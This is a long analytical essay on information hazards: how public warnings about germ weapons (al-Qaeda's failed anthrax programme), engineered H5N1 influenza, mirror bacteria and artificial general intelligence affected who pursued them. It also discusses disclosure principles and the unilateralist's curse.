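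Al-Zawahiri was writing to Atef, according to a book by the journalist Peter Bergen quoted on the website 911plus. He reported on a book he had mostly read and found useful, and attached a list of further books and scientific articles for somebody to obtain. The published part of the message does not name the book. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, suggests it was a 1973 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies disarmament. This is a guess, though others before al-Zawahiri had learned about weapons from people who wanted to get rid of them.

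Al-Zawahiri's remark about the enemy must be his own comment, although it appears in a list of facts that he says the book emphasises. No Western book could have told him how al-Qaeda first noticed these weapons. It is unclear which weapons he meant. In quoting the sentence, Leitenberg inserts "biological weapons" in brackets, and Bergen inserts "chemical and biological". Bergen's reading fits better, because the programme that followed covered both.

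### What al-Zawahiri might have heard

Al-Zawahiri did not name an official or a broadcast, but Leitenberg writes that he was referring to William Cohen, the American defence secretary. On 16 November 1997 Cohen appeared on ABC television with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population, a claim Leitenberg considers greatly exaggerated. Leitenberg's source for the connection to al-Zawahiri is a personal communication, and Pita and Gunaratna say only that the connection is possible. They also repeat an allegation that a photograph of Cohen holding the bag turned up in Afghanistan. If it did, someone there had noticed him, but that may have been after April 1999.

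Cohen's bag of sugar illustrated how little anthrax might kill a great many people, whereas al-Zawahiri wrote about how easily the weapons could be made, so it is not a close match for the message either. Two other warnings from 1997 are closer. In August Richard Danzig, later secretary of the Navy, and a co-author wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that biological weapons were "so potent and so cheap" and that the technology was readily available. In October the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that chemical and biological weapons were relatively easy to obtain and did not require large or expensive facilities. Al-Zawahiri was a doctor and was asking for articles from Western medical journals, so he could have come across Danzig's, though nobody has shown that he did.

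Al-Zawahiri may not have had any particular warning in mind, since he wrote that the enemy had expressed its concern repeatedly. According to Leitenberg, the usual line between 1995 and 2001 was that bioterrorism was a matter of when, not whether. Leitenberg argues that such inflated predictions aroused interest in germ weapons in "the wrong audiences". His main evidence is al-Zawahiri's message, so his argument can't be used to confirm what the message says.

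George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, thought instead that al-Qaeda had become interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack demonstrated that chemical weapons, at least, could be built. Anyone in Afghanistan would have had difficulty distinguishing the publicity about the attack from the official alarm that followed.

### A programme for a few thousand dollars

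Atef and al-Zawahiri started their programme in May 1999 and called it al-Zabadi, Arabic for curdled milk. Pita and Gunaratna put its budget at $2,000 to $4,000. The higher figure is still less than the $6,000 the American government promised Szilard and his friends in 1939, even without adjusting for inflation.

Al-Qaeda's first effort seems to have been chemical. After several months, al-Zawahiri called that work "wasted effort and money". Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* names Atef and Midhat Mursi, better known as Abu Khabab, as the men who directed the setting up of the biological programme.

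Al-Zawahiri had told Atef in April that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and a message in June proposed looking for one in educational institutions. They found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at the Pakistan Council of Scientific and Industrial Research. Rauf had a doctorate and used his professional standing to approach laboratories in Europe. In letters to al-Zawahiri, he admitted that he had failed to obtain either a dangerous strain of anthrax or vaccines to protect the staff. He also complained about the lack of money and asked for at least his air fare. According to Leitenberg, he was unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri, dissatisfied with his results and attitude, dismissed him in 2000.

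His successor was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a university in California. Al-Qaeda found him through Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in South-East Asia. He spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar, and gave up when the Americans invaded that autumn. He then asked a scientist in Indonesia for help, but the scientist refused. The Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December.

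By February 2002 American forces had examined more than 110 sites in Afghanistan. Their commander, General Tommy Franks, said they had found signs that al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons but no evidence that it had made any. American and Malaysian security officials later said the programme had been at an early, conceptual stage.

In March 2005, however, a presidential commission on American intelligence concluded that al-Qaeda's biological programme had been extensive, well organised and further along than analysts had thought. The commission cited reports that the group had isolated "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax, but added that the reports might be unreliable. One of its members told Leitenberg that these claims deserved no less scepticism than the pre-war claims about Iraq's germ weapons.

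Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, goes further than the commission, writing that Rauf and Sufaat established a laboratory and obtained anthrax strains, and that only the American invasion stopped them. But Rauf reported failure in his own letters, and according to Pita and Gunaratna, he had left before Sufaat arrived. A harmless strain used to vaccinate animals was available in Afghanistan, which may explain some of the reports. Harmouch's claim about the invasion is better supported, because it did end the work, and nobody knows what Sufaat might have achieved with a few more years.

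### Attention, ease and fear

Al-Zawahiri's sentence mentions three things a public warning can convey: that a kind of weapon exists and deserves attention, that it is easy to make, and that the enemy fears it. In the funding model, drawing attention to the weapon makes the recipient consider a programme at all. Saying that it is easy to make raises the chance of success (p) and lowers the cost (C), and the enemy's fear raises the value of succeeding (V).

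Drawing attention to weapons that were already widely known is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Al-Zawahiri cannot have meant literally in his message that al-Qaeda hadn't known about them. Pita and Gunaratna write that al-Qaeda had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. According to Long War Journal (2005), Abu Khabab had also been working on them before the message, either alone or for Egyptian Islamic Jihad, the group al-Zawahiri led. The same article describes the message as a complaint that al-Qaeda had been slow to see what the weapons could do. The enemy's warnings may therefore have led al-Qaeda's leaders to give an existing interest higher priority.

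Al-Zawahiri also had a reason to stress the Americans' worries, since he was trying to interest Atef, the head of the military committee, in a project and they were a good argument for it. Paul Harteck had likewise told the German army about a uranium explosive when he needed money for research. Al-Zawahiri may have believed everything he wrote, but his message shows which argument he thought would persuade Atef, and not necessarily what had first persuaded al-Zawahiri himself.

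The claim that germ weapons were easy to make is the most specific of the three, and it was badly wrong. Even states with money and laboratories had struggled. Leitenberg notes that Iraq's programme failed in the early 1970s and again between 1974 and 1978. Aum Shinrikyo, which was far richer than al-Qaeda, spent four years on germ weapons and never had a dangerous strain of anthrax. Leitenberg was publishing on Aum's failure by the winter of 1999, too late to influence al-Zawahiri's message in April.

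Some of the evidence that germ weapons were easy to make was also weaker than it sounded. In the late 1990s the Pentagon had a small team set up a laboratory with commercial equipment and produce a harmless substitute for anthrax. Tara O'Toole, a prominent biosecurity expert, later cited this as proof that about four people, only one of them trained in biology, could do such work undetected. Leitenberg replies that the team had eight to ten members, many with postgraduate degrees, and that four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work. The project was meant to test whether such a laboratory could be detected, so the organisers had made sure the team would succeed.

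A recipient who believes that a technology is easy to build may think even a very doubtful programme is worth starting. In the earlier example, where trying costs 50, the recipient needs a chance of success above 0.05. If warnings convince the recipient that trying costs only 2, any chance above 0.002 is enough. But the recipient will then spend only 2, which will buy almost nothing if the real cost is 50.

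Al-Qaeda's budget fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. Leitenberg also thinks the group was short of money at the time, which could also explain the low spending. Al-Zawahiri wasn't completely misled, since he wanted a specialist from the start, but he still seems to have expected results within months on a few thousand dollars. As with the 600-gram estimate in Britain, a small first step exposed the mistake. After the correction, the British still thought a bomb was feasible, while al-Zawahiri found that he needed people and materials he couldn't get.

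The enemy's fear is the hardest of the three effects to judge. Al-Zawahiri told Atef that these weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and very difficult to defend against, but he seems to have taken at least part of this from the book. Terrorist groups use weapons largely to cause fear, however, so an American official who looks frightened on television is evidence that the weapon would serve that purpose. A group can even use the fear without having the weapon. In 2001 bin Laden said that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as a deterrent", although the Jamestown Foundation points out that neither programme was advanced enough to deter anyone. Years of American alarm presumably made the bluff more believable.

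Al-Zawahiri's message is good evidence that one leader connected American officials' warnings with his own interest in the weapons. It can't show how much each of these effects mattered, or what al-Qaeda would have done if the officials had kept quiet. The evidence would be stronger if other al-Qaeda documents contained the same account, or if al-Zawahiri had written that the group had rejected the idea until then.

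### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Writers on germ weapons often pair this case with the story of Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who led Japan's biological weapons programme. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". Ishii is supposed to have reasoned that nobody would bother to ban a weapon that didn't work.

The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence about al-Qaeda. Lewis and colleagues attribute the inference to Japanese officials in general, and the story is usually told without a dated document in which Ishii gives the ban as his reason. The timing adds little support. Ishii began work in Manchuria in 1932, seven years after the Protocol but only a year after Japan had seized the territory, which gave him a remote place to work and prisoners to experiment on. He also had to win over his superiors, and an ambitious officer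 might argue that the great powers feared germ weapons enough to ban them, whether or not that argument had convinced him.

The Geneva Protocol's ban was weak evidence that germ weapons worked. States find it easiest to give up weapons they don't expect to need, so the ban may equally mean that the diplomats thought germs useless. The Protocol was mainly about gas, which armies had used on a huge scale in the First World War, and a single clause extended the ban to bacteria. Anyone who took that clause as proof that germ weapons worked was mistaking evidence about gas for evidence about germs. The Protocol banned only the use of the weapons, not research or production, and Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970.

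If the story is true, Ishii learned much less from the ban than al-Zawahiri did from the Americans, because the Protocol didn't suggest that the weapons were cheap or simple. Al-Zawahiri, however, relied on a reluctant microbiologist who needed money for his air fare. Ishii's programme was far larger and deadlier because he had an army and a state budget behind him, and Japan used germ weapons in China.

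### The case for warning in public

The officials who raised the alarm in the 1990s wanted the United States to prepare. Hospitals can't stock medicines for an attack nobody has mentioned, and legislators seldom fund defences against a danger their voters have never heard of. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity expert, made a stronger version of the argument to Congress in 2005. He said that defences take several years to build, so what terrorists can do today matters less than what they will be able to do when the defences are ready. The spread of biotechnology, he said, would "inevitably" bring germ weapons within their reach. Leitenberg answers that this may take much longer than several years. But Epstein's point doesn't depend on the date, as long as preparing takes longer than noticing the threat.

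Supporters of public warning can also point to the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The letters proved that somebody could carry out a biological attack, although the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a researcher in the government's biodefence programme and had nothing to do with al-Qaeda. Within four years the government had committed almost $30 billion to biodefence. Most of the political will for this spending evidently came from the attacks of 2001, and it is hard to say how much the earlier warnings contributed.

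Warnings can also lead defenders to prepare for the wrong kind of attack. The director of the World Trade Center recalled that security experts had told him chemical and biological attack was "the coming wave". He therefore bought protective suits and training for his staff, but al-Qaeda destroyed the buildings with aircraft.

None of this required anyone to say that the weapons were easy to make. Several American specialists of the time, including David Franz, the deputy commander of the Army's biodefence laboratory, explained the obstacles as well as the danger. Such careful explanations would have been less alarming to Congress and less encouraging to al-Zawahiri. They also carry a risk, because a group can learn what to work on by reading why earlier groups failed. Al-Qaeda's leaders didn't need that help, however, because they knew by 2000 that they lacked a dangerous strain and a scientist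 willing to work with it. By most accounts, they still had neither at the end of 2001.

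## Biologists' warnings about engineered influenza and mirror bacteria

The American officials who warned about germ weapons in the 1990s were describing what other people might build. Biologists have since warned about things they had built themselves or hoped to build. In 2011, influenza researchers announced a dangerous result after finishing the experiments. In 2024, 38 scientists warned against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, at least ten years before anyone could make one.

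### The influenza announcement of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it often kills those who catch it. Lewis and colleagues cite official counts of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases, which is a fatality rate of 53 per cent, although they give it as 58. Mild cases probably go uncounted, which would make the true rate lower. But a flu with a much lower fatality rate can still kill many people. The 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million with a rate of about 2.5 per cent.

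In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. The American government had paid for the work.

Both men had submitted papers to journals, and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, reviewed them. In December the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. Influenza researchers suspended this kind of work while American, Dutch and World Health Organization officials met. The Dutch government also tried to apply its export controls to Fouchier's paper. In March 2012 the board considered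 revised versions and reversed its advice. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

By the time the board met, Fouchier had already announced in a talk that H5N1 could be made to spread between mammals. The virus had circulated for years without starting to spread among people, so a virologist could reasonably have doubted that it ever would. The talk removed much of that doubt. In Bostrom's terms, Fouchier had already disclosed the idea hazard, and the board was debating the data hazard.

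Whether the idea was the more useful part depends on who heard it. Suppose that success requires the virus to be capable of the change, to which everyone gives a chance of 0.2, and a team capable of producing it. A state laboratory puts its own ability at 0.8 and a group of amateurs puts theirs at 0.01. (The numbers are invented.)

| Estimated chance of success | State laboratory | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
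| Before the announcement | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| After the announcement | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| After the methods as well | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The state laboratory learns nearly everything it needs from the talk, and the methods only save it some time. The amateurs gain more from the methods but are still very unlikely to succeed. The board's original advice therefore made sense as a precaution against moderately skilled people, but much less sense as a precaution against a government.

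Withholding the details also put defenders at a disadvantage, because health agencies that monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for. The mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. The announcement had already released what a capable attacker could use, and the board proposed to withhold the information most useful for surveillance. Meanwhile, anyone following the months of public argument could learn which experiments the experts feared.

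There is no public evidence that any government or group started a weapons programme because of the talk. Such a programme would probably be secret, but a contagious flu is a poor weapon for anyone whose own population could catch it. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments about publication largely unresolved.

Much the same thing happened a few years later, when researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that specialists in synthetic biology already knew this was possible, but most other people did not until news articles explained what it implied. Esvelt leaves open whether the benefits of the work justified the risk, but objects that scientists keep discussing safety after the event.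 He argues that if other experts had known of the plan, they could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as practising on a virus with no especially deadly relative.

### Life in the mirror

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

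Some biologists wanted to build mirror life. *Regenesis*, a book by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented it as self-contained. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, they expected it not to interact with or affect other life, which would make it safe for experiments. Viruses could not infect mirror organisms in a factory, and nothing would digest them.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same property in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Church was one of the paper's 38 authors.

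They argue that the immune system might not respond to mirror bacteria, because it recognises and attacks microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. Without that response, mirror bacteria could multiply unchecked and perhaps kill their host. They wouldn't need to be adapted to a particular species, so a single strain might infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

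Outside the body, viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would have trouble using some nutrients, but the authors think there are enough nutrients without handedness for mirror versions of common bacteria to grow. They could not rule out that an invasive mirror bacterium would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

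The evidence for all this is indirect, since no mirror bacterium exists. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally prepares proteins for display to immune cells, and that they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Concluding from these results that mirror bacteria could kill a forest requires several further inferences. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, acknowledged in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively.

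The paper said the capability was "likely at least a decade away" and would require large investments and major technical advances. Two of its authors gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health in 2025. They explained that scientists cannot yet make mirror versions of all the necessary parts, and that nobody has made even an ordinary living bacterium entirely from non-living parts. *The story of mirror life* (2025) quotes Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the group's leaders, as saying it was "probably quite some ways off", and gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024), which describes the work of the paper's four Stanford authors, calls the possibility "far in the future".

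The Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria states that building mirror bacteria within a decade would take something like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies. That project cost about three billion dollars, roughly a million times what al-Qaeda spent on germ weapons after American officials had called them easy to make.

Neither the idea of mirror life nor the fear of it was new. *Science* had printed a letter about the danger in 1992, and a 2010 *Wired* headline said that mirror cells could transform science "or kill us all". Chemists kept working on the components anyway, and from 2016 they were trying to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins. A researcher who wanted to make mirror life in 2024 already believed it was feasible. The warning gave that researcher a detailed argument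 from respected colleagues that success would be a catastrophe.

### The decision to publish

The authors had to decide whether to draw attention to the subject. They worked out their position in a group chaired by Szostak and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, which had put a synthetic genome into a bacterium in 2010. Most members were sceptical at first. A manuscript of the paper has the words "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" on every page.

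The people consulted first seem to have been mainly the eventual authors, who included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity experts as well as synthetic biologists. Funders also knew. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker long interested in catastrophic risks, gave the group money and staff help, and further support came through a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The paper's acknowledgements list no outside reviewers.

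*Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the technical report's rationale for its own release. The rationale concedes that publication inevitably draws attention to a destructive possibility and that publicity isn't always the best way to deal with a threat, but it gives two reasons for publishing anyway.

One reason to warn publicly about mirror bacteria was that well-meaning scientists were working towards creating them. Several funders had supported such work, and a researcher unaware of the danger might even make the organism hardier for an ordinary laboratory purpose. An accident could then do irreversible harm. No one can ask scientists around the world to avoid this work without telling them what it is.

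The authors' other reason concerns misuse. They argue that a malicious group could not make mirror bacteria on its own for many years, so it would learn very little that it could act on soon. It would need legitimate scientists to develop the difficult parts first. The obstacles could remain if scientists avoided those parts and suppliers watched who ordered certain materials. But ordinary scientific progress would gradually reduce the obstacles, so the discussion had to begin before that happened.

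Adamala and colleagues wanted research aimed at creating mirror bacteria prohibited, and they asked funders to make clear that they would not support it. They also recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, some of which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They thought little would be lost under these limits, mainly because chemists can make those molecules without bacteria.

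### Guidance on disclosure

Lewis and colleagues had proposed three principles for handling hazardous information in biology. Scientists should try to anticipate a hazard before they do the work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. The American board could not follow the first principle in 2011 because it saw the influenza papers only after the viruses had been made. The mirror-bacteria group did follow it, warning of the hazard at least a decade before anyone could build the bacteria.

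Esvelt also proposes that experts from several fields confidentially review certain plans before any experiment begins and suggest safer versions. He and his colleagues published a method for spreading engineered genes through wild populations only after consulting such experts, who agreed that it would be hard to misuse. The genes spread slowly, are easy to detect, and can be overwritten. He urges authors not to cite hazardous details that are already public, and he leaves out the references for one of his own paragraphs for that reason.

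His concern is that it takes "just one well-meaning scientist" to release something that nobody can take back. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each disclose a secret on their own, the decision falls to whoever thinks least of the danger. Suppose that disclosure would be a mistake, and that each of N scientists who know the secret has a 5 per cent chance of judging otherwise. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is

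1 − 0.95^N

The chance that the secret gets out is 5 per cent with one scientist, 40 per cent with ten and 86 per cent with 38, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning.

The usual remedy is for everyone who knows to discuss the matter before anyone acts, and then to follow the group's view. Requiring unanimity would make disclosure too easy to block. If disclosure were right and each of the 38 had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there would be an 86 per cent chance of at least one objection. A majority vote avoids both problems, as long as the members don't all make the same mistake.

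The mirror-bacteria authors decided together to publish, and every author contributed to later drafts. But a scientist who thought publication unwise could have declined to join, so the 38 signatures don't amount to a vote among everyone who knew.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to building a mirror bacterium, which is a reason to publish warnings. If 20 laboratories could one day make one, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead because it doesn't know the danger, the chance that at least one does so is 88 per cent. If a public warning cuts each laboratory's chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance drops to 18 per cent. The warning may also inspire somebody who wants to cause harm, and that risk counts against the gain. For an organism that only large, well-equipped teams could attempt, the gain is probably much larger than the risk at first.

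The comparison may change over time. Lewis and colleagues advise authors to consider how hazardous information will become as techniques get cheaper, as well as how hazardous it is today. Extremists who read the warning in 2024 had no hope of making the weapon it described. If a small laboratory can do the work in 2050, the extremists of that time will know about the weapon too. Those who issued the warning answer that scientists and governments can keep the work difficult. The case for publishing therefore depends partly on restrictions that other people would have to adopt and maintain for decades.

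The decision fits the third principle least well. A short public warning might have been enough for funders, but the technical report examined in detail how somebody might make mirror bacteria and what would make them more dangerous. The authors could have shown that part only to selected experts. However, most of the authors had themselves needed detailed analysis to be persuaded, and synthetic biologists elsewhere were unlikely to give up a long-standing ambition because of evidence they weren't allowed to see. Secrecy had also made it harder to check the botulinum claims of 2013.

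On balance the guidance supports what the group did, but this is a weak test of the guidance because Esvelt and Gregory Lewis were applying their own principles. Esvelt signed the paper in *Science*, and both co-wrote the technical report.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for early genetic engineering fifty years before. They said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A few months later, an article in Think Global Health said that, as far as the writers' team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

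Participants at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June largely agreed that nobody should make such organisms. The organisers also approached the people most likely to build them. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo, held by a Japanese society for research on synthesising cells, where James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund made this case by video.

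The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy stated that they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms. Sloan runs a programme on how living systems might arise from non-living matter, so it could plausibly have received proposals for such work. Sloan had also begun supporting the Dialogues Fund.

Official advisers mostly opposed creating mirror life as well. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and experts convened by the British Government Office for Science recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can replicate. Germany's biosafety commission was a little more reserved, seeing serious possible risks but wanting work on mirror molecules to continue and calling for a broad debate. In February 2026 an American and a Chinese policy organisation jointly stated that nobody should ever create mirror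 life. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear "red lines" the same year, though none of these bodies has the power to ban the work.

Almost two years after the warning, its supporters were still asking for binding rules. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news, describes a conference in Singapore on 28 September 2026 and a RAND strategy from July that aims to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life. In October, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times called for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

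Some scientists think the evidence does not yet justify the alarm. In a letter to *Science*, specialists in glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, argued that immune systems might recognise some mirror sugars. According to kz24.news, British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but could also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Others accept that there is a risk but consider bans premature. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* says that discussion has so far concentrated on the dangers, and also points to "exciting opportunities".

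Researchers can narrow these disagreements without making the organism. *Microbial Primer*, a review published in 2026, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients, because they would face the same mismatch that mirror bacteria would face with nutrients in nature. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* uses computer models to study how well existing drugs would bind to a mirror microbe. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect such a microbe with light. The warning led to new research on defence and on the size of the risk.

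As of January 2026, nobody was publicly trying to create mirror life, and there was no sign that the warning had attracted anyone to the idea. This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a laboratory with this goal would now lose colleagues and funding by announcing it, whereas before 2024 it had good reason to do so. A government that wanted the organism for harmful purposes would not have announced it before or after the warning.

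### Why the likely builders stepped back

In the funding model, most of the earlier warnings raised p, the chance of success, or V, its value. The warning about mirror bacteria lowered V. For a scientist who accepts the analysis, V is negative, because the organism could kill the scientist's own family along with everyone else's. Better evidence that the project is feasible then gives that scientist more reason to avoid it. This reasoning works on nearly everyone with the skill and money to try, except someone who wants indiscriminate destruction.

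A uranium bomb would give its owner an advantage over an enemy. According to an article in Think Global Health, it is hard to imagine anyone wanting mirror bacteria as a weapon except an extremist group trying to do as much harm as possible. No government had reason to fear that a rival would make them first, so the warning didn't come with news of a rival, as Einstein's had.

Scientists also gave up little by stopping. According to the Venter institute (JCVI), they had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, but none of them was about to finish. They had no product to abandon or completed paper to withdraw. Kay could support the warning while his laboratory went on developing mirror drugs because chemists make these drugs directly and, he told the University of Utah, they carry none of the dangers of a cell that copies itself.

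The authors' standing probably helped as well. Several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who disliked the field. The 1992 letter and the 2010 article had neither such a group behind them nor a detailed analysis, and they changed little. But a warning from the builders isn't enough by itself. Fouchier and Kawaoka were builders too, and influenza researchers resumed work after their moratorium. They had finished experiments and believed the results would help protect people from a virus that already existed.

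Some of the warning's apparent effect may have come from organisation. The fund that supported the authors went on to help arrange the conferences, and some of the people who later promised restraint had backed the project. The earlier warnings had no staff to follow them up. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the argument from that of two years of persistent meetings.

Researchers show the least restraint where it would mean giving something up. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also be a central part of a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made several mirror-image enzymes, is not among the 38 authors. He has proposed guidelines for synthetic organisms of either handedness, and he insists on distinguishing mirror molecules from mirror life. Writers in Think Global Health concede that nobody yet knows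 where to draw that line or how to enforce it.

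## The idea of superintelligence and the founding of AGI companies

The warning about mirror bacteria gave most biologists a reason to stop, but several people who accepted a comparable warning about artificial intelligence founded companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Ego, fear and money*, which draws on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) call it a paradox that those who profess the greatest fear of AI are often working hardest to build it.

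The warnings may have helped to start these companies. Around 2010 most AI researchers thought AGI too remote to be worth discussing. A few writers insisted that it could arrive within decades and would then decide humanity's future, for good or ill. They were urging caution, but a founder or an investor could also conclude that AGI would be enormously valuable and that hardly anyone was trying to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to saying this in 2023, when he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to bring AGI closer. Yudkowsky is the best-known of the writers who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

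### From Good to Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, made the central argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early, and he raised the danger only through the condition that the machine be docile.

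Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first ten take just under four years in total, but if each takes a quarter longer, they take more than 66. Good couldn't know which was closer to the truth. He thought somebody would probably build the first machine before 2000, but he had little evidence for this. In terms of the funding model, he wrote mostly about V, the value of success, and said little about p, the chance of it.

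Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to make superintelligence arrive sooner. (The singularity is the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development.) Within a few years he decided that a superintelligent machine would be catastrophic unless somebody first worked out how to give it safe goals, and the institute turned to that problem. Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune with PayPal, was an important early donor. He and the other supporters had therefore heard arguments both for building such a machine and for fearing it.

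Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "information hazard", brought the subject to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as a dense book that unexpectedly became a best-seller. Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. He also thought that a project far enough ahead of its rivals might be able to shape the world's future alone. He saw this as a reason to avoid a race, but someone who expected a race anyway could conclude that they had to win it.

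In his long review *Superintelligence*, Ben Goertzel (2015), who was trying to build AGI himself, understood Bostrom to want AI development heavily regulated and perhaps restricted to a small group of government-approved researchers. The founders of the AGI companies accepted the danger and the stakes much more readily than this remedy. The argument was still little known outside their circle, and Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that many senior intellectuals were unaware of it.

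The vocabulary has since become common in the industry. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers believed the singularity had begun. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

### The first money for DeepMind

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's three founders, learned that AGI was feasible from an optimist, the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He told TIME in 2023 that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer. He then estimated a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and he has kept to that estimate. In 2003 he went back to university, where he won a prize for a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". By his account, the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton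 and Yoshua Bengio thought his prediction "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds in 2023. At DeepMind he would test job applicants' reactions by telling them how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it could be, and many found the subject "completely bonkers".

Legg didn't need a warning to convince him that AGI was possible. According to Metz and colleagues, all three founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, and his clearest contribution to the company was introducing Hassabis to Thiel in 2010. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to start with chess. Thiel loved the game, and Hassabis had once ranked second in the world among players under 14. Thiel and his venture capital firm agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), making him the company's first major investor.

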